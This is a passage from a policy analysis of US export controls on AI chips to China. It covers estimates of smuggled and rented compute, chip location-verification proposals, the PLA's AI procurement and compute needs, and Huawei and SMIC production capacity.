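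Epoch AI made its grey-market estimate by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so this method is too imprecise to use alone. Its median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the reported cases. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either, but some of that narrowing comes from the averaging rather than better evidence.

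Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (summarised in CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from the CNAS paper. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the paper's 2024 figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because of news of the Super Micro indictment.

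Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later acknowledged smuggling, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had done so, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission does little to show how many chips are smuggled. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

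### How much computing power Chinese firms use abroad

Rental is harder to measure than smuggling because cloud companies rarely publish their customers' names, and until November most of these contracts were legal, so prosecutors had no reason to investigate them. The known deals vary widely in size. According to Tan, INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which have roughly the computing power of 37,500 H100s. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding their own operations in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

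ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate uses a range of possible sizes for each known project, adds ranges for less visible rentals in America, Europe and Asia, and multiplies the result to allow for unreported deals. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. The estimate already includes data centres that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding the chips of Chinese subsidiaries would count many of them twice.

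King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated lower and upper limits instead. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reported deals. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted the chips that cloud companies do not own, those sold to China and those reserved for American AI laboratories. The remaining 9 million or so make up the whole rental market, and King thinks China's true share is probably close to the lower limit. Both researchers relied on many of the same press reports, so a large unreported contract could make both of them wrong.

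Chinese companies seem able to use the overseas chips for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can do this, because of delays over long distances, but during training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same data centre, and the engineers in China mostly send instructions and receive results. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

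### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act addresses diversion. Senator Tom Cotton's original May 2025 version would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. An August 2025 House version (House Rules Committee, 2025) allowed a year. The House Rules Committee's June 2026 amendment starts with a government assessment of which methods would work. The version added to the defence bill in December would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal.

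One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a coded message from a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds, while a chip in Johor could respond in one or two.

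*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the main objections. Critics argue that a government that controls its own networks could fake a chip's location using proxies or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for checks based on internet addresses, but it matters less for timing checks, because an added delay can only make a chip appear farther away. Timing checks still depend on the code inside the chip staying secret. A missing answer is also ambiguous, since some data centres are cut off from the internet for security and large operators do not run every chip all the time.

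The cost objection to software-based checks is weak. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the chip software, which is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. Changes to the chips themselves would typically take two to three years, so the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic for anything beyond software.

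Foreign customers may also distrust chips that send information to the United States. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Buyers elsewhere could turn to other suppliers for similar reasons. Nvidia seems to have accepted this risk. On 30 November 2026 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

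None of these location checks would detect rental. Aolani's chips could pass every check from the right building in Malaysia while running ByteDance's programs. Chips already smuggled into China would probably go undetected too, unless their new owners installed the tracking software.

### Limiting remote access

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The act would extend export law to the remote use of a chip, so BIS could require licences to rent out chips located in the United States as well as abroad. The November rule cannot cover domestic rentals, because a chip that an American company installs in Virginia has never been exported. The negotiated defence bill also contains remote-access language, which Senator Dave McCormick supported.

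Two members of the House introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) explains that existing law stops cloud companies from giving customer records to the government. The bill would let them report suspected misuse. Because reporting would be voluntary, it would produce some useful leads but no count of Chinese rentals.

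The main argument for limiting rentals is that banning the sale of a chip achieves little if the same customer can rent it. Opponents reply that individual rentals are small. Some are, such as INF Tech's 2,300 chips, which are enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a new frontier one. But Tencent's 15,000 B200s are in the range of a frontier training run.

Tan also raises the loss of intelligence. American agencies can legally collect information about foreign customers from US cloud providers, and would learn less if those customers left. But Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries for this reason, so the agencies would lose little intelligence if foreign rental were closed off. Closing it off might even push some Chinese companies towards data centres in the United States, where the government can watch them more easily and cut them off quickly.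 On this view, the gap that the November rule leaves open has some value, at least for customers without military links.

Retaliation is a more serious concern. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, and it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 after Washington extended its controls to Chinese subsidiaries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule on 17 November, two days before it took effect (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). Southeast Asian governments may also object, because their data centres would lose customers under the rule. Some data centres could switch to Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

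Cloud companies would have to do most of the enforcement by finding out who their customers really are. A Chinese developer could spread its work over several unconnected providers or rent through a firm with hidden owners. BIS, which already struggles to check physical shipments, would have to rely on what the providers tell it.

### Why licensed sales understate access

By ChinaTalk's middle estimates, Chinese buyers legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, smugglers brought in 452,000, and Chinese companies could use 1.03 million abroad. On these rough figures, legal imports made up about a quarter of China's access to foreign chips. Even the lowest estimates for smuggling and overseas use add up to about 790,000, well above the highest estimate for legal imports, 570,000.

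Licensed sales were an even smaller share, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to sell to China without a licence. A strategy based on BIS's licence records would miss most of those chips, along with the smuggled and rented ones. Estimates of chip ownership would fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that its totals for China exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent offshore.

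Licence records could also be a misleading measure of a policy change. When Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China in November 2026, licensed sales fell, but a customer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia instead would have lost no computing power and might have gained faster chips. To judge what a refused licence achieves, the strategy would have to estimate how much of the refused computing power the buyer could get elsewhere.

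## Adversary military AI and what American chips add to it

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the strategy to assess how much AI chips add to adversaries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Estimates of how many chips China can use do not measure this. Almost all the detailed public evidence concerns China, and most of it comes from procurement and contract award notices published by units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

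### The four capabilities

Military capability, in the narrow sense used here, is the ability to command forces, find targets and attack them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe a PLA request for a system that could control more than 80 drones or aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. All three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre whose staff have done much of the work on Chinese military purchasing.

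McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a PLA unit sought a system for intelligence work, to run on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The unit wanted the system to translate documents, pick out key facts, analyse flight paths and compare images.

In one request for surveillance technology, the PLA wanted storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. In another, it wanted an AI tool to screen what thousands of people, possibly its own personnel, post on Chinese social media. But military purchasing records miss most Chinese surveillance, because controlling the population is not mainly the PLA's job, and China has spent more on internal security than on defence in recent years.

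AI chips can add to a military's cyber capability, meaning its ability to break into, disrupt or defend computer networks, even without running an AI model. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force ordered servers with chips in the class of Nvidia's A100 and required that they run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of guesses. Hashcat is not AI, but it benefits from the same parallel arithmetic. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, describes the order.

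These categories overlap. Software that recognises ships in satellite images serves intelligence in peacetime and targeting in war. Propaganda fits none of the four very well, but the PLA has asked for a system that would collect video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages as raw material for deepfakes. The strategy would need a rule for such cases; otherwise two agencies could count the same system under different headings.

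### The argument for refusing chips

The argument has four premises: the PLA is adopting AI; it uses American chips or relies on Chinese companies that do; its AI needs a lot of computing power; and the PLA would be less capable if the United States refused to sell the chips. There is good evidence for the first two. The third is true of some military uses but not of many others, which matters because small numbers of chips are hard to keep out of China.

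### How far the Chinese military has adopted AI

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages: machinery, then networks and data, and now "intelligentisation", the use of AI and related technologies. This fits the PLA's theory of war, which is to paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. AI could help find these targets quickly. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA distrusts its officers' judgement and hopes software will make up for this.

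CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) gives some idea of the scale of the PLA's AI purchasing. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched with keywords, had a language model sort the results and checked some of them by hand. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,249 notices between May and December 2024, 20 per cent more than the 1,039 in the same months of 2023, though the study gives the increase as 16 per cent.

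China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so the AI contracts in this sample come to roughly 0.1 per cent of its military spending. The PLA is making many small purchases. Probasco and colleagues got the same impression from more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI for use on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Many requests were for detecting submarines and ships, an area where the PLA faces a stronger American navy. But the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was paying for experiments and prototypes.

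Language models have become more prominent since then. China's first military language model dates from 2023, and its uses include planning, allocating forces and analysing intelligence, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run models from Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers a joint investigation by two House committees, describes both requests. The PLA seems to have favoured DeepSeek in 2025, when Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders naming it and only one naming Qwen.

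The Pentagon agrees that the technology is useful to the PLA. Its December 2025 annual report, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), lists possible uses of language models, including coding for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and tailoring propaganda. The Pentagon's view carries some weight because it can draw on classified information, but the quoted lines don't show that the PLA has put language models into service for these purposes.

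### What procurement notices cannot show

A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the product arrived, that it worked or that any unit came to depend on it. Probasco and colleagues say they could not tell how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting these systems.

The totals leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most advanced work. But not all of the 9,000 requests are for AI systems, because CSET's definition of "AI-related" covers virtual reality equipment and data storage, and its team leaned towards including cyber projects that did not mention AI.

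The notices that the PLA makes public are also a biased sample. The PLA seems to advertise openly to reach commercial companies that have not worked with it before. The large weapons programmes of state-owned arms makers are less likely to appear, so the notices may make Chinese military AI look smaller and more experimental than it is.

Outsiders have trouble checking the evidence. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive. Reuters could not verify all the tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that studied the PLA's use of DeepSeek.

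Adding up notices from several studies also risks counting the same project twice. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attack and defence. The unit wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The notices could be for two projects or two stages of one. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

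### Military-civil fusion

Many of the PLA's AI suppliers are ordinary technology companies. This is partly what Beijing intended with military-civil fusion, its policy of having civilian technology and firms serve military needs and vice versa. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy, with reforms to let civilian firms compete for military contracts. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its aims.

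Data from McFaul and colleagues show that the supplier base has spread beyond the older defence sector. They studied the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts, out of 1,560 that won any. Almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. However, 11 of the 15 biggest winners came from the older defence sector. The researchers relied on what each firm said about itself, so some of the apparently private companies probably have undisclosed state ties. They are also unsure whether the policy caused this pattern.

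Most of these private firms and universities are not under US sanctions, so a licensing official who refuses every known military company would still miss them. Private firms also win most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based military tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

The large AI companies' ties to the military are looser and harder to assess. Khawam notes that the US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the two companies that received H200s in 2026, as a Chinese military company. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the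 unit and Zhipu, but did not describe what the visitors discussed. The report has an annex on the subject.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a PLA unit can download one and run it on its own machines without any relationship with the company.

### American chips in the PLA's purchasing records

The PLA was buying American AI chips before the export controls began. CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. That is a very small number, even for a partial count.

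WireScreen's later study covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a specific AI chip model. The A100, which has needed a licence since October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the A800, a weaker version that Nvidia made for China, in 70. The newer H100 appears in 58 and its Chinese version, the H800, in 17. A record can be for one card, a whole cluster or a failed tender, so these counts don't measure how many chips were obtained. But they show that military buyers kept looking for restricted chips after each new set of controls.

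The largest contract WireScreen documented was for a cluster of 474 linked servers, priced at about $55 million. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US export blacklist since 2015. If every server held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. Many clusters include servers with no AI chips, so the true number could be much lower.

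Most of the other known purchases are far smaller. A PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2025 the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close defence ties, bought a server with eight A100s, according to dearhueman's *Chinese Military Universities Bought Sanctioned Nvidia AI Chips Through Super Micro*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, lists a state-owned telecommunications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s. It also lists a maritime university with defence industry links that wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. The AI OVERWATCH Act might not cover the gaming cards.

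Some military users rent chips instead of buying them. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed an agreement worth about $2.8 million for chip time from Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 160 chips running for a year. Bloomberg found that universities with military links began trying to get H200s through brokers and rentals in June 2025, half a year before Washington agreed to allow any sales.

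The records may also understate how many of the chips are American. Many PLA notices require domestic technology, and some units have tried to meet this requirement by having Nvidia chips installed in servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so the servers look Chinese on paper.

American chips also help the PLA indirectly, through the models that Chinese companies train on them. DeepSeek is the clearest case. It trained models on Nvidia hardware, and the PLA has sought those models for command, cyber and propaganda work. A trained model keeps its abilities when it moves to another kind of chip, so a PLA unit with only Huawei hardware can still benefit. American chips could contribute less over time, because Zhipu reportedly already trains on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their services on domestic ones.

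### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military would not depend on American chips. Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. Central News Agency's *US investigation* (2026) reports that when WireScreen published its findings in June 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson called it "silly" to think that the PLA would rely on "dozens of used GPUs", and added that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications.

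The PLA has named Nvidia's chips in hundreds of procurement notices over six years, which contradicts any claim that it is uninterested in them. The security risk Huang describes is real, but it is much more serious for a weapon in service than for a laboratory's research cluster. If Washington cut off support for the cluster, the laboratory would lose some time.

Nvidia has a better case that the PLA does not depend on American chips. Reuters found that PLA affiliates already use Huawei chips and are seeking more, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from their records how much the PLA relies on American ones. If the military's direct purchases were the only concern, Nvidia could well be right that domestic chips would be enough. But its reply leaves out the role of American chips in training the models the PLA uses. The PLA can run DeepSeek's model on a Huawei chip,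 but that model would be worse if DeepSeek had never had Nvidia chips for training.

### How much computing power military uses need

The PLA laboratory requested the sixteen H100s to run a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek and a smaller Qwen model. At two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s together have 160 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could run several copies at once. Many of the other tasks in the PLA's requests, such as recognising a ship in an image or cleaning up a sonar signal, use much smaller models.

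One of the PLA's larger computing jobs is mapping normal conditions in the world's oceans so that a submarine stands out against them. This takes so much data that the PLA issued separate requests for storage and computing power. In July 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. That is about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which a dozen modern servers could provide.

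The PLA's approach so far does not seem to depend on the most advanced AI. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the CSET researchers describe a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is counting on gradual gains. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Beijing's goal is to apply AI widely, not to build artificial general intelligence. Wide use can still take a lot of computing power, because every user adds to the load. But a military could introduce AI gradually, and most tasks would not need the best model.

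Cyber operations are the most important exception. A better model can find software flaws that a weaker one would miss, and thousands of copies can search at the same time. Feith, who supports strict controls, pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in this field. CNAS (2026) concludes that Chinese models can already "contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations".

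### A thousand chips and a million

The table compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, the PLA gets 1,000 H100s. In the second, Chinese companies, with the PLA among their customers, get a million.

| | 1,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, with eight chips in each | 125 | 125,000 |
| Electricity, including cooling | 1.4 megawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Time to do a training run that would take 50,000 chips three months | 12.5 years | Three months, using a twentieth of the chips |
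| AI agents at work at one time | About 1,900 | About 1.9 million |
| Size relative to Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling through 2025 | 0.15 per cent | 150 per cent |

An agent here is an AI model working through a long task by itself, such as searching a network for weaknesses. The estimate assumes a model with a trillion weights of one byte each. One copy of the model needs sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and can serve perhaps 30 agents at a time. The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Different assumptions would change all these numbers, but the ratio between the two columns would stay at a thousand to one.

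A thousand chips would be enough for most of what the PLA has publicly asked for. They could analyse satellite images, run weapons simulations and adapt published models to military work. They could even train a respectable language model from scratch. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word-fragment of text, and Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion of these:

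6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 1,000 of them would train Llama 2 in about 25 days. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is well behind current models, but it can summarise and translate documents.

No export policy is likely to stop the PLA from getting 1,000 chips. The Hao Global smuggling case alone involved 1,776 H100s. To hold the PLA to fewer than 1,000, the US government would have to stop nearly all smuggling and rental, and then prevent Huawei from supplying replacements. CSET warned in its 2022 study, before the controls began, that rules aimed at particular military users would probably not be enough, because the PLA buys from companies and universities that use American chips.

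With a million chips, Chinese developers could train a frontier model, run many experiments at once and still have most of the chips left to serve users. The government could put very large numbers of AI agents to work on foreign networks. Washington also has much more influence at this scale. A million chips need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and smugglers would have to move 125,000 servers, whereas licensed exports could supply that many chips within a year or two. BIS's January 2026 rule limits exports of a chip to half of its US sales, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips. The institute expects such sales to help the Chinese military too, because the United States cannot feasibly control who uses the chips or for what.

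The two cases are connected, though. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but once the model exists, the PLA could run nearly 2,000 agents on its first 1,000 chips, which is already a large cyber force. Withholding a million chips could delay the model and limit how widely China uses it, but it would not keep the model from the PLA. The licences for ByteDance and Tencent, for up to 100,000 chips each, would be enough for a frontier training run, so even a sale well short of a million chips could bring the model sooner.

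### Whether denial would reduce the capability

The controls appear to have had some effect. The Pentagon's December 2025 report found that limits on advanced chips had constrained China's AI industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It also found that smugglers had probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American chips for projects of potential military significance. In WireScreen's records, some PLA tenders failed and suppliers ran short. John Costello's study of those records concludes that the controls made chips more expensive to acquire at every stage but did not cut the PLA off.

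Higher prices do little to stop a military from buying chips. If chips are scarce, Beijing can supply the PLA first and leave civilian companies with the shortage. Refusing an export licence would then mean slower chatbots or fewer experiments at Alibaba, while the PLA's projects continued. This is the main reason to doubt that denying China chips directly weakens its military, and it applies most strongly to projects that need few chips.

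McFaul and Bresnick argue that denial could still weaken the PLA by slowing the civilian companies that build its models. As far as they know, China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the state, and the PLA is adopting those models, so a chip shortage that holds back the laboratories should hold back the PLA too. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the effect. If the PLA takes two years to put a new model into service, a delay of a few months at DeepSeek may be hard to notice. The same delay would matter far more in cyber operations, where a unit can start using a new model within days.

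The PLA and its suppliers can also learn from American models without American chips. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities distilled from American models. Distillation still takes chips, but it lets a developer skip many of the failed experiments behind the original model. If the committees are right, withholding chips will achieve less unless American companies also get better at detecting distillation.

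Andrew Lohn of CSET argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that winning the AI race does not guarantee any military benefit unless a country has a plausible way of turning better AI into victory. A model may write excellent intelligence summaries that commanders don't trust or can't act on in time. The same doubt applies to the case for denying China chips. Anyone who claims that chips strengthen the PLA should be able to describe the steps in between. This is much harder for command decisions than for cyber operations, where it is fairly easy: more chips allow more agents, which find more flaws, which let the PLA into more networks.

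On present evidence, the case for refusing to sell chips is strongest when a sale is large enough to speed up frontier training, and when the concern is cyber operations. Refusing sales is a weak way to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, since weapons projects need so few chips. Better data could change this assessment. Analysts could start with WireScreen's records and compare how often PLA chip tenders failed before and after each set of controls, what prices the PLA paid, and how long it took to adopt each new Chinese model.

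### Russia, Iran and North Korea

There is far less public evidence on the other countries of concern, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and none of these procurement studies covers them. None of the three has an AI industry like China's, so they are closer to the thousand-chip case. Small shipments could help their militaries a lot and would be very hard to stop. Licence policy matters less here, because no US administration is likely to approve a large sale to any of them.

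Adversaries other than China may gain more from Chinese models and services than from American chips. Anyone, including a military unit in a sanctioned country, can download a Chinese model with published weights. In April 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence on the Iran war that they said exposed US forces (cited in Mahmood's 2026 testimony to Congress). If such a firm used American chips to process its data, an export licence for a customer in China could help a military elsewhere. The strategy would therefore have to assess these adversaries' access to Chinese models and services, as well as any chips they obtain themselves.

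## Counting China's AI chips

A Chinese laboratory that cannot get Nvidia chips can try to buy Huawei's, so the effect of refusing an export licence depends partly on how many AI chips China makes. The AI OVERWATCH Act calls for a count covering fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Neither Huawei nor its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, publishes one. The public figures are either company targets that reporters obtained or analysts' estimates based on factory capacity and memory supplies.

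### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory builds many copies of a logic die on the wafer, tests them and cuts them apart. The share that work is the yield. A packaging company then joins one or more good dies to stacks of memory, and some of the packages fail too. The logic dies therefore limit output to:

chips a year = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

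Memory also limits output, to the number of working stacks divided by the number each chip needs. Output is the lower of the logic die and memory limits, or lower still if the packaging lines are full. A company with logic dies for seven million chips and memory for one million can finish only one million chips. Total computing power is the number of finished chips multiplied by the performance of each.

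Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Huawei chips. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. If the estimate is right, a wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would not become a finished chip until 2027, so any capacity SMIC added after April would not increase its 2026 output.

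### Die size and yield

The simplest model of yield treats defects as specks that land at random on the wafer, any one of which ruins the die it hits:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

The defect density multiplied by the area is the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none. This chance falls as dies get larger. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the table uses an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre. It also assumes that SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month and that every package works.

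| Die size | Dies that fit on a wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 square millimetres | 143 | 45% | 64 | 7.7 million |
| 665 square millimetres | 80 | 26% | 21 | 2.5 million |

The smaller chip uses 40 per cent less silicon than the larger one, but the same wafers produce three times as many of the smaller chips. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank its dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise suggests that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

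The figure of 20,000 wafers is the most that Huawei would need according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The resulting 7.7 million chips are about five times the 1.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. At this defect density, Huawei could get enough dies for 1.5 million of the smaller chips from fewer than 4,000 wafers a month.

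This suggests that something other than logic dies is limiting Huawei's production, but the result depends heavily on the defect density. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same 20,000 wafers would give only 2.3 million chips, and above about 0.6, fewer than 1.5 million. The little evidence available suggests that SMIC's defect density is somewhat above 0.2. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of roughly 20 per cent on the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. That yield would fit a defect density of 0.2 if the dies are about 800 square millimetres, or 0.4 if they are about 400.

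The formula counts some usable dies as failures. Designers can switch off the broken parts of a die and sell it as a slower chip, and Chinese companies do this, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报). Two analysts could report different yields for the same wafer, depending on whether they counted the slower chips. The table also leaves out packaging failures. With the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, 7.7 million chips would fall to 6.1 million.

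### SMIC's capacity

Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to make its most advanced dies with an older technology, deep ultraviolet lithography. It exposes the same layer several times in slightly different positions to draw patterns finer than one exposure allows. The extra steps take time and make defects more likely. Cambricon's best chips use a 7-nanometre-class process called N+2, and the Ascend 950 uses N+3, the denser successor to N+2.

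Estimates of how many such wafers SMIC can process differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC wants to increase capacity five-fold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of 20,000. The same article puts combined capacity for everything at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 at 7 nanometres and below alone.

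If the low figure is right, the 20,000 wafers in the table would have been SMIC's entire advanced output, which Huawei's AI chips have to share with phone processors and other designers' chips. With half of those wafers and a defect density of 0.5, Huawei would have enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend 950s a year, so logic dies could be nearly as scarce as memory.

SMIC's own accounts do not show how many advanced wafers it makes. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers, equivalent to about 496,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for AI chips, with 97.3 per cent of capacity in use. These figures cover all its processes, old and new. Even 60,000 advanced twelve-inch wafers a month would be 12 per cent of the total, so the utilisation rate mostly reflects older products such as power-management chips.

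Industry reports leave little doubt that the advanced lines are also full. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the research firm ICTIME, told 经济观察报 in November that customers had already been promised almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would come only in the second half. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the wafer shortage as a more immediate problem than chip design. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips.

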